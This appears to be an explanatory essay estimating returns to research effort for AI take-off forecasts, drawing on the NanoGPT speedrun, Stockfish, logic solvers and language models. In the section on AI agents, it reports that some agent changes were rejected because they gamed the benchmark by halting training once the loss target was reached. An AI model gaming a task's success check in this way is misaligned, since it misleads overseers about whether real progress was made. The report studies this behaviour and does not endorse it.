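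It is less clear how much the method would help outside the contest. The test passages include extracts from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that also appear a few times in the table. On passages like these, Brunborg reports a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary text, such as stock phrases and advertisements. But a model that reaches a loss of 3.28 by looking things up has probably learned less than one that does so without hints, so the sixfold gain may overstate how much faster it is to train a capable model.

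### What such a small model can show

Some discoveries from the contest have been useful at much larger scales. The best known is Muon, an optimiser, which is a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters at each training step. It set the third record and was the only newly invented idea among the first 20. METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted it.

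Many of the other improvements also work on somewhat larger models. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though the gains are slightly larger for the smaller model. On a second track, for a model of 350 million parameters, contestants made most of their progress in a single step by reusing what had worked on the first. But Jordan expects some of the tricks not to work on larger models, and leading companies train models far bigger than 1.5 billion parameters.

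The more serious limitation is that the contest misses the improvements that have mattered most at the frontier. Large savings have come from scale-dependent improvements, changes in method whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach finds no speedrun improvements that are clearly scale-dependent. Contestants have little reason to look for them, since a method that only helps in a run a million times larger won't set a record. The fixed dataset also rules out gains from better training text.

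The contest's 33-fold gain in two years also overstates the rate of progress, because much of it came from catching up with research published since 2019. Gundlach treats the starting code as roughly equivalent to GPT-2's original design and spreads the gains over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. That gives an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year, almost all of it from doing fewer calculations rather than doing the same calculations faster. This is close to an independent estimate for models of this size, based on experiments that tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023.

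One of the contributors told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and ran most of their experiments on a single chip. If the same were true of AI research in general, a company could expect much faster progress from having many more researchers, even without buying more chips. But a speedrun experiment takes minutes, while METR points out that measuring exactly how well a new training method works for a frontier model may take millions of dollars of computation. The speedrun is therefore weak evidence against a compute bottleneck at the leading companies.

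### How AI agents have done

METR wanted the figure for human effort so that it could compare people with AI agents. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same gain. Suppose human labour costs $2,500 for each 1% gain in training speed, and an agent quickly finds improvements worth 1.2% but then gets stuck. A human would need $3,000 to match the agent, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000, and the human achieves more only on larger budgets.

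METR had six models try to improve on record 78, set in March 2026 at 85.6 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to about $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the model and its experiments. The apparent gains by two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random variation in training times. The other four made real progress, with expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, gaining about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. Each of these gains is roughly what a person achieves in one or two records. If Opus 4.8 used its full budget, it spent about $6,700 per 1% gain, nearly three times the estimated cost of human labour.

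The comparison depends heavily on METR's estimate of human effort. If people needed $10,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400, and if they needed $1,000, it would be $120. Since the estimate leaves out a lot of human work, the true horizons are probably longer than the published ones. The agents used their chips wastefully, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But METR thinks cheaper experiments wouldn't have changed the horizons or the largest gains by much.

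The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and judged about 70% of them good enough to accept. One favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training text, which the agent found by measuring where training time was spent. The maintainer rejected two other changes as brittle. One stopped training as soon as the loss reached 3.28, and the other stopped adjusting part of the model once the loss was close to that target. Most of the work was "fiddling with knobs", adjusting settings in ways that would be less useful for other models.

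Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* describes an explanation that Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR had already proposed for this pattern. Their "apple-picking model" compares an agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. The robot may find low apples that people have missed, but running it twice won't bring in twice as many, because the rest are too high. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in March 2026 that agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. If the model is right, take-off depends on how quickly new AI systems become able to find harder improvements, since extra copies of the same system would soon run out of improvements they could find. METR's results fit this explanation only partly, because the newer AI models were still making slow progress after spending thousands of dollars.

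AI systems have quickly improved at the contest. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested only whether agents could reproduce 19 records that people had already set. By March 2026, four official records credited an AI system alongside a person. One of these systems, Aster, cut the time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 after eight rounds of changes. *Aster* (2026) reports that two earlier AI records were gains of 0.9% and 1.3%. The fourth system, Station, found that the software had been ignoring one of its settings, an error that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four records as a deep idea, but most recent human records weren't deep either. In June, Wang (2026) reported that a system from the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.3, a gain of about 3%.

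Agents have also competed on a separate track, where they try to reach the target in the fewest training steps by changing only the optimiser and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes giving GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 two weeks on the company's idle chips. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. The agents needed about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of chip time for this 2% gain. The contributors METR interviewed had spent only enough on all of their records to rent a chip for about 1,000 hours at 2024 prices.

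Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* is a later, larger comparison, covering 153 runs by 18 models. In just under nine days, Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from the starting code's 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record, which was then 2,600. Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's test, closed 39%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. The models may have remembered some of these improvements rather than discovered them. When METR started agents from an older record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", and it could name several later records when asked.

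## The Stockfish chess engine: ten years of tested changes

Stockfish is a free chess program, developed by volunteers, that plays better than any human. Unlike the NanoGPT speedrun, it has a public record that includes the changes that failed.

A chess engine searches through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. The computation required grows quickly as the engine looks further ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves per turn, where looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six turns ahead means evaluating a million. Programmers can save computation by having the engine skip unpromising moves, or by making its evaluations more accurate so that it doesn't need to look as far ahead.

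### How volunteers test a change

Before 2013, one developer ran most of the test games, and a contributor to the forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* called testing "a real bottleneck". Gary Linscott then built Fishtest, a network that spreads the games across volunteers' computers. According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, a developer submits a change, and the volunteers' computers download the engine with and without the change and play the two versions against each other.

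Each test may contain only one idea. The changed engine must do well in fast games and then in slower ones, which in 2013 meant 16,000 games followed by 60,000. Tests need this many games because most improvements are tiny. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a change that makes the engine 0.7% faster has about an even chance of passing the slower stage. Even if a change passes, the maintainers can reject it for making the code too complicated.

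Most changes to Stockfish fail. For Stockfish 15, developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, so they rejected about 98.5%. Developers can still reuse some rejected changes, since Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* lets them combine two small changes that narrowly failed and test them again as a pair.

Nobody has recorded how many hours the developers worked, but we can make a rough guess. If each of the 13,000 changes took an average of two hours to think of, program and submit, the total was 26,000 hours, or 13 person-years. Many changes only adjust a number and take minutes, while a new idea can take days. An average of half an hour would give about 3 person-years, and an average of four hours would give 26.

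Thirteen person-years equals 100 people working five hours a week for a year. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Fishtest had 162 developers in its first five years, along with 1,130 people who lent their computers. It seems unlikely that 100 developers were active at once, so the true figure is probably below 13 person-years.

### From playing strength to efficiency

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, counting a draw as half a win. To estimate r, we need to convert Elo points into savings in computation. Erdil and colleagues use the formula

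efficiency gain = exp(ΔElo / 143)

where ΔElo is the rise in rating. A gain of 99 points therefore equals a doubling of computation, because 143 times the natural logarithm of 2 is about 99. Stockfish 15 was 36 points stronger than its predecessor, which is equivalent to having 29% more computation. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would take about 36,000 tested changes. With two hours for each change, that is 36 person-years, compared with roughly one for a doubling in the NanoGPT speedrun.

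The 143 comes from the project's measurements, in which making the engine 1% faster added 1.43 Elo points in slow games. But the developers only tested speedups of up to 16%, and the formula extends the result to much larger speedups. By this formula, the 400 points that Stockfish gained between 2016 and 2021 amount to a 16-fold improvement in efficiency.

### The neural network of 2020

Stockfish's largest single jump came in August 2020, when its developers replaced most of its handwritten rules for evaluating positions with NNUE, a small neural network trained on evaluations of millions of positions. Experts had written the earlier rules and tuned them on Fishtest. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the engine can update part of the network's calculation instead of repeating all of it. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

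Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points in 60,000 fast games and 89 in 40,000 games with more thinking time and processing power. By the formula, either gain means that efficiency nearly doubled. The engine gained this much despite examining only half as many positions per second, according to Chess.com's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. After further tuning, Stockfish 12 was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11, as Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

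Most of the work behind this jump happened outside the project. Yu Nasu introduced NNUE in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Hisayori Noda adapted it for Stockfish. *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), by the shogi developer YaneuraOu, explains that shogi programmers had borrowed heavily from Stockfish for about five years but had developed their evaluation methods independently. Fishtest's records include the gain from NNUE but not the years of shogi research behind it.

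For a forecast of take-off, the research effort should include Nasu's and Noda's upstream work, but not the whole history of shogi programming, since most of that work had other purposes and some of it relied on Stockfish. Even with a generous allowance for upstream work, the jump might have taken less effort than an equal gain from ordinary tested changes. Five people working full-time on the network and its adaptation for two years would amount to 10 person-years. Gaining 93 points at Stockfish 15's rate would have taken about 34,000 tested changes, or 34 person-years at two hours each.

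The network also made Stockfish more dependent on computation done elsewhere. The developers trained Stockfish 14's network partly on billions of positions that another engine, Leela Chess Zero, had evaluated. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a Leela network. The efficiency formula counts only the computation Stockfish uses while playing, not the computation used to produce this training data.

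### An estimate of r just below 1

Erdil and colleagues fitted the growth equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, measuring effort by the number of Fishtest tests completed per day. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. Doubling the number of tests per day would therefore raise the growth rate by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency would lower it by about 28% if the number of tests stayed the same.

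Dividing λ by β gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 1.1, which includes the threshold of 1. If the model is right and its errors are normally distributed, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1. Epoch AI describes the result as weak evidence against an explosion, but gives it more weight than its estimates for other kinds of software because the chess data are better.

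Even if r were exactly 0.83, progress would slow only gradually. λ and β are so close that each doubling of efficiency would take just 6% longer than the one before. If the first took six months, ten doublings would take about six and a half years, compared with five years if r were 1.

Dividing the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests gives a much higher r of 2.4. But Stockfish's growth probably hadn't settled at a steady rate. With an r of 0.83 and tests growing by 23% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by only about 19% a year. On this view, Stockfish was still benefiting from early, easy gains.

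Even the better estimate may be biased, in either direction, because progress could also have affected the number of tests. After the 2020 jump, for example, developers had a new kind of evaluation to experiment with. To separate the two effects, Erdil and colleagues needed something that changed the number of tests without otherwise affecting progress, such as a donor lending a thousand processors for unrelated reasons. They couldn't find anything suitable.

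The number of tests also depends heavily on computing power. Volunteers' machines played roughly a billion games in the year before Stockfish 15, or about 75,000 for each change tested. By Stockfish 16, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores at once, and the announcement of Stockfish 17.1 describes reliable testing resources as "key for the progress of the engine".

If AI systems proposed a thousand times as many changes and Fishtest had no more computers, most of the proposals would sit in a queue. They could still help by choosing better ideas to test, since people's success rate was only about 1.5%. But the 0.83 comes from a period when ideas and computers increased together, so it would be too optimistic for a take-off in which only the number of ideas increased.

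### Adapting to bigger computers

Progress on fixed hardware might also be slower because some improvements are only useful on fast computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize for an experiment to separate chess software that is better on any machine from software that is better suited to new, faster machines. He proposed running a new engine on an old computer and an old engine on a new computer, and measuring how much computation each needed to match its opponent. Other researchers have tried a similar comparison with logic solvers.

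hippke (2020), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, had already done the first half in *Measuring hardware overhang*, limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine to simulate slower computers. The engine reached world champion Garry Kasparov's rating with the power of a 1994 desktop computer. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had needed a supercomputer with 480 specialised chips. hippke estimated that the total reduction in required computing power was two to three orders of magnitude, though it was smaller on even older machines, where no algorithm could do very much.

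*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old engine needed about 32 times as much computation to match the new one. When hippke slowed down the new engine, it matched the old one with about a thirtieth of the computation, though this result came from only ten games. The two figures are nearly the same, so adaptation to faster computers seems to have mattered little over those eight years. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish in the same period, so software improved more than hardware did.

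These games also help address a common objection to Stockfish's ratings. The project measures progress by playing new versions against old ones, which exaggerates gains. Stockfish 13 was 631 Elo points ahead of Stockfish 3 in the project's own tests, but only 379 points ahead on a rating list that included many other engines. Under the formula from Erdil and colleagues, these leads imply 83-fold and 14-fold gains in efficiency, respectively. hippke directly measured a 32-fold gain, which is between the two.

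This matters for r, which is inversely proportional to the Elo gain from doubling computation. If 631 points correspond to a 32-fold gain, or five doublings, each doubling is worth 126 points instead of 99, and r falls from 0.83 to about 0.65.

More recent evidence suggests the opposite correction. According to its announcement, Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14 with roughly the same quality. A sixfold gain should be worth 256 points by the formula, but versions 15 and 17 added only 36 and 46, so version 16 would have had to add the other 174, more than the neural network did in 2020. Doubling computation therefore probably adds less than 99 points for today's engines. If it had added less than 82 points throughout the period, r would have been above 1. The standard error of 0.15 doesn't include this uncertainty.

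Adaptation mattered much more over a longer period. hippke also tested Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13. The two engines were evenly matched when Rebel examined 800 times as many positions per move. When both had the same thinking time on a modern processor, Rebel lost 1,893 of 1,911 games and drew the other 18, which put it about 940 Elo points behind.

Moving Rebel from a 1994 computer to a modern one, with about 200 times the computing power, raised its rating by only 274 points, or 36 for each doubling. At that rate, Rebel would have needed another 26 doublings to catch up, or tens of millions of times as much computing power. The new software was therefore worth about 800 times as much computing power at Rebel's level of play, but far more at Stockfish's. Even the figure of 800 is too high for a real 1990s computer, because both engines had 128 megabytes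 of memory, far more than was common at the time. One commenter on Christiano's post thought Stockfish's neural network wouldn't have fitted into a 1997 machine.

hippke concluded that software accounted for about 77% of the rating gain over this period. Thompson and colleagues seem to find almost the reverse. They collected data on 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that differences in computing power explained 88% of the differences in strength, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points.

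Computers and algorithms improved over the same decades, so a comparison based only on computing power attributes to hardware much of the gain that came from programmers' work. By this estimate, Rebel should have gained about 557 points from its 200-fold increase in computing power, twice what hippke found. The 88% is better understood as the combined contribution of faster computers and the software written to take advantage of them.

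Programmers still needed better hardware to make the 800-fold improvement, because they found many of Stockfish's improvements by playing enormous numbers of test games on modern machines. With computers 200 times slower, the volunteers who tested 13,000 changes for Stockfish 15 could have tested only about 65 in the same way, and would have kept about one. They could have played faster games or looked only for larger improvements, but they would have missed most of the small gains that Fishtest was built to find.

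## Logic and optimisation solvers: software gains against hardware gains

Progress is easier to measure in solvers for logic and optimisation problems than in chess software. Each problem has a definite answer, so researchers can run an old solver and a new one on the same computer and compare how long they take. For chess, researchers have to convert ratings into savings in computation, and the conversion is uncertain.

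A SAT solver (short for "satisfiability") takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A or B must be true" and "B and C can't both be true". It either finds values that meet every condition or proves that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in chip designs, among other things. Trying every combination of values is impractical even with 100 variables, which have about 10^30 combinations.

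A linear programming solver finds the best quantities within a set of limits, for example how much of each product a factory should make to earn the most from a fixed supply of labour and materials. In integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline sends. Solvers usually begin by ignoring this requirement. If the answer is 2.5 planes, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with at most two planes and one with at least three. Each case may need splitting again, so the number of cases can become enormous.

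### New solvers on old computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared software progress with hardware progress. They ran three new solvers, from 2016 and 2019, on a computer from 1999, and three old solvers, from 1996 to 2003, on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, against 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. But when Fichte and colleagues counted every problem that at least one of the three solvers could manage, both sides solved exactly 124. They concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. They also ran the two remaining combinations:

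| Problems solved by at least one solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

Better software alone raised the number of problems solved by 37, as did better hardware alone, but the two together raised it by 111. This may just be because many of the 200 problems happened to be slightly too hard for either improvement alone. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, is more direct evidence that some new software depends on new hardware. It solved the most problems on the modern computer (195, against 188 for the 2016 solver Glucose), but only 77 on the 1999 computer, where Glucose solved 106. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's developers tuned it for modern machines.

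The starting date also affects the result. The biggest advance in SAT solving, clause learning, came in the late 1990s. When a solver with clause learning reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. All six solvers in the contest had this technique, so the comparison covers only what came afterwards. Fichte and colleagues also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that implement successive generations of methods in a uniform style. On the 2019 computer, the one with clause learning solved 98 problems and the most basic one solved 4. A contest that began with the solvers of the early 1990s would probably have favoured software much more.

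### Optimisation solvers from 2001 to 2020

The time leap challenge counted problems solved, which doesn't show how much faster the software became. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) measured speed directly in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They ran commercial solvers from the start and end of that period on one modern computer and compared the fastest solver of each generation on each problem. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 9 times as fast at linear programming and 50 times as fast at integer programming.

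To measure hardware progress separately, Koch and colleagues ran one old solver on both a Pentium III, a chip from around 2000, and the modern computer, which was about 20 times as fast. Hardware therefore contributed more than software to the speed-up in linear programming, but less in integer programming.

The software figures include some hardware progress, because the new solvers could use up to eight processor threads and most of the old ones could use only one. Developers had also tuned the new solvers on some of the test problems. But the figures leave out problems that the old solvers couldn't solve. In one standard collection of 240 integer problems, the old solvers failed on 149 even when given a day on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved these in under two minutes.

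Faster hardware would have helped the old solvers little with these problems. Across all the tests, only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours, so twelve times as much computing time made few extra problems solvable. Better algorithms could avoid most of the work. On one problem, an old solver had to examine 28,354 cases and took 32 hours on the Pentium III. A new solver on the modern computer needed only one case and finished in under three seconds.

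This kind of progress can make extra hardware less useful. Chip makers now improve performance mainly by adding processor cores to each chip, which lets a solver examine many cases at once. That doesn't help if the algorithm has already reduced the problem to a single case. Koch and colleagues conclude that algorithmic and hardware progress no longer reinforce each other as they once did. If AI research were similar, a freeze on hardware would slow progress less than the SAT results suggest. But memory still mattered, because the switch to 64-bit computers let the new solvers handle far larger linear problems.

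### How the choice of problems changes the answer

Koch and colleagues measured a speedup of 50 for integer programming, excluding problems that the old solvers failed on. They show that including these problems would have made the result depend on how failures were scored. If each failure had counted as taking the full time allowed, the speedup would have been 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Adding a heavy penalty for failures would have raised it to 8,125. They therefore kept the speedup separate from the number of newly solvable problems.

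Selecting the problems afterwards can exaggerate progress even more. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) discusses a set of SAT problems that a researcher had picked to show how fast solvers were improving. On one of them, a 1994 solver took 311 seconds and a 1996 solver took 0.02 seconds, making it about 15,000 times faster. It is unclear whether both ran on the same hardware. Another problem in the set remained unsolved by every solver up to 2008.

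Grace trusts competitions more, because the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows how the solvers will do. Between the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions, which used the same hardware, the time needed to solve industrial and handcrafted problems fell by about 13% a year. It fell by 16% a year for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, and by 8% for those that had taken less than a second. A benchmark with harder problems will therefore tend to show faster progress.

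Grace found that algorithmic gains were roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains across SAT solving, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. Grace warns that fast-improving fields attract more attention, so many of these estimates are probably optimistic.

In 2010, the US president's scientific advisers wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors in many areas. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) points out that their data came only from solvers for linear problems. Those data may also overstate progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a benchmark on which linear programming software improved faster than Moore's law for 21 years, but notes that the benchmark was designed by the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company,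 who had an incentive to show a lot of progress.

Sherry and Thompson wanted a more representative sample. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to identify 113 families of algorithms, each containing the methods for one problem. For 110 of these families, they calculated how quickly the number of steps had fallen and compared this with the growth in chip performance.

| Items in the problem | Improvement per year in the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
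|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Better algorithms often help more on larger problems because they slow the growth in the number of steps as problem size increases. A simple way to sort n items takes about n² steps, while a better one takes about n log n. The better method cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for 1,000 items and about 33 million for a billion. Part of the advantage of better algorithms therefore depends on better hardware, which makes much of the growth in problem size possible.

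Nearly half of the algorithm families had improved very little at any problem size. Some of their algorithms are provably the best possible, so further research could not improve them by this measure. At the other extreme, 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year. Solvers are well known partly because they have improved a lot, so they are a poor guide to how much a randomly chosen algorithm would improve.

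Sherry and Thompson count steps in the worst case, which isn't the same as running time, and some of the theoretical gains have never been useful in practice. Their method can also miss practical gains, because it counts the improvement as zero when both the old and the new algorithm take exponentially many steps in the worst case. It therefore counts no improvement for SAT solvers, although they have improved a lot on the problems people want to solve.

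### What the author counts imply for r

None of these studies measured how much research the improvements took. Grace considered the question but mostly collected data on results, because it is hard to tell how much time people spend on a project and how much they borrow from a wider community. Erdil and colleagues estimated r from their yearly author counts. Their median estimates are 3.5 for SAT solvers (90% range 1.3 to 6.9) and 1.1 for linear programming (90% range 0.2 to 3.1).

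Each estimate uses a single average rate of progress, a count of authors and an assumed starting range for r, centred on 1. Simply dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in authors gives 4.2 for SAT and 1.5 for linear programming, so the starting range lowered both estimates.

Erdil and colleagues don't give the number of authors, but their ratios imply that it doubled about every 8.3 years for SAT and every 9.5 years for linear programming. Dividing these doubling times by the doubling times of efficiency shows how much r depends on the measure of progress:

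| Problem and gain | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Simple estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, assuming Moore's law | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.2 |
| SAT, assuming a 20-fold gain in 20 years | 4.6 years | 8.3 years | 1.8 |
| Linear programming, 9-fold in 20 years | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.5 |
| Integer programming, 50-fold in 20 years | 3.5 years | 9.5 years (assumed) | 2.7 |

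The 4.2 for SAT is almost certainly too high. Fichte and colleagues found that software had mattered at least as much as hardware, and Erdil and colleagues took this to mean that software efficiency had kept up with Moore's law, doubling every two years, or growing about 1,000-fold in 20 years. But Koch and colleagues found that a modern computer ran the same solver only about 20 times as fast as a Pentium III. Much of the growth in computing power went into extra processor cores, which old solvers can't use. SAT software that matched a 20-fold hardware gain would have doubled in efficiency every 4.6 years. This is close to the rate in Grace's competition data, 13% a year, or a doubling about every five years.

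For linear programming, Koch and colleagues cite an earlier study by the solver developer Robert Bixby, who found that algorithms became about 1,000 times as fast between 1987 and 2001. That is about 64% a year, compared with 12% a year over the next two decades. If the number of authors grew at the same rate throughout, the slowdown implies an r of about 1.7 with a λ of 1, or 0.9 with a λ of 0.4, roughly the value for Stockfish. This is only a rough check because the two studies used different test problems, but it shows that even a severe slowdown is compatible with an r above 1.

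### How many person-years?

We can only guess at the total effort. Suppose 1,000 people published on SAT in 2018. If the number of authors had been doubling every 8.3 years, the total from 1997 to 2018 would be about 10,000 author-years. People who publish on SAT also teach and work on other subjects. If they spent a fifth of their time on SAT, the total effort would be about 2,000 person-years. A tenth of their time would give 1,000, and half would give 5,000.

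Counting solvers instead gives a lower figure. Fichte and colleagues mention an archive of more than a thousand SAT solvers, almost all that have ever been released. If two people each spent three months on every solver, the total would be about 500 person-years. This estimate could be too high, because many of the solvers are small variations on earlier ones, but it also leaves out theoretical work and unreleased programs.

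If efficiency rose 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, these totals imply that each doubling took between 100 and 500 person-years. The higher figure assumes that authors spent a fifth of their time on this work. This range is several times the rough figure of 36 person-years for Stockfish.

An author count is even less suitable for optimisation solvers. Many people who publish on linear programming are applying it to hospitals or power grids, not making solvers faster, and solver developers may publish very little. According to GAMS's *Progress in MINLP Solver Technology* (2022), specialist companies now dominate the development of linear and integer solvers. If four companies had each employed 15 developers for 20 years, they would have done 1,200 person-years of work, and an author count could have missed nearly all of it.

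Commercial effort may also have grown faster than the number of authors. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists solvers released since 2019 by Cardinal Operations, Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo, some of which already rank among the fastest. Most came too late to affect the comparison that ended in 2020, but they would matter for any estimate that included later years.

Failed work is even harder to count, because companies don't disclose everything they add to their solvers, let alone what they tried and abandoned. Koch and colleagues report that each new idea helps with a smaller share of problems than the last, so developers may have had to try more and more ideas for the same overall gain. If total effort, including commercial work and failures, doubled more often than every 6.3 years, the simple estimate of r for linear programming would be below 1.

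## Image and language models: what made training cheaper, and how many people it took

Neural networks are the most relevant case for take-off because automated AI researchers would be trying to improve them. Their efficiency is harder to measure than a solver's, because a network improves gradually as it trains, whereas a solver either finishes a problem or doesn't. Researchers therefore have to pick a level of performance and work out how much computation a network needs to reach it.

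The unit of computation here is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. If an old method takes 10^20 FLOP to reach a given loss and a new one takes 10^19, the new method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 10. The count covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led to the method. It also leaves out programming tricks that let a chip do the same operations faster.

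The simplest way to measure the gain from better algorithms is to train old and new networks side by side. This is too expensive for the largest language models, so most estimates for them come from statistical comparisons of models that companies and universities had already trained.

### Early estimates

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI compared later networks with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. They trained each network on the same images until it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and measured how much computation that took. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

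A few new designs produced the whole gain. GoogLeNet needed about a quarter of AlexNet's computation, MobileNet an eleventh, the two versions of ShuffleNet a twenty-first and a twenty-fifth, and EfficientNet a forty-fourth. The gain would have been 30-fold rather than 44-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 of their 90 passes through the images, when the network had almost reached its final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown attribute part of the gain to architecture search, in which a computer tries many designs automatically, but their figure doesn't include the computation these searches use.

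*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used a statistical model to estimate that the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. It also estimated that better algorithms had contributed about as much to image recognition as growth in computation.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It treated each year of algorithmic progress as equivalent to adding parameters and training text, and estimated the yearly increases that best fitted the recorded losses. The computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period it fell by a factor of about 22,000, though growth in computation contributed more to the improvement in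 performance.

### Current estimates and why they differ

Loss on a fixed text is a poor measure of recent models, which companies train to solve problems as well as to predict words. Most tests of problem-solving are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 tests into one scale. If two models have taken some of the same tests, their scores can be used to compare the difficulty of the other tests they took. GPT-5 and a model from 2023 can therefore be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

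They then separated algorithms from computation with the equation

S = k ln F + b

where S is a model's score on the scale, F is its training computation, k is the benefit from extra computation and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share one training method. The average for three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

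The leading models' scores rose by 0.55 a year in total, so by this estimate slightly more than half of the improvement would have happened without bigger training runs. But the sixfold figure depends heavily on k. The original Llama family gives a gain of fivefold a year, Llama 2 fourfold, and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from no gain to 50-fold.

Anson Ho, the lead author of both language-model studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026 and found that the ranges in published estimates spanned 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, so researchers often must estimate a trend from a few models. In one extreme case, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the computation, a month after Grok 4's release. At that rate, the gain over a year would be about 240 million-fold.

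Statistical models have a different weakness. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false, and the researcher Parker Whitfill found in a critique that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. Test scores can also exaggerate progress if companies train their models specifically to do well on the tests. But most estimates only partly capture gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Ho's best guess for the gain across all training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold.

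Ho points out that DeepSeek-V3's design is fairly similar to that of GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Yet if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2.

### Many small gains and two large ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They ran ablation experiments, removing one improvement at a time from a modern model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than a third of the computation, and the best saved less than half.

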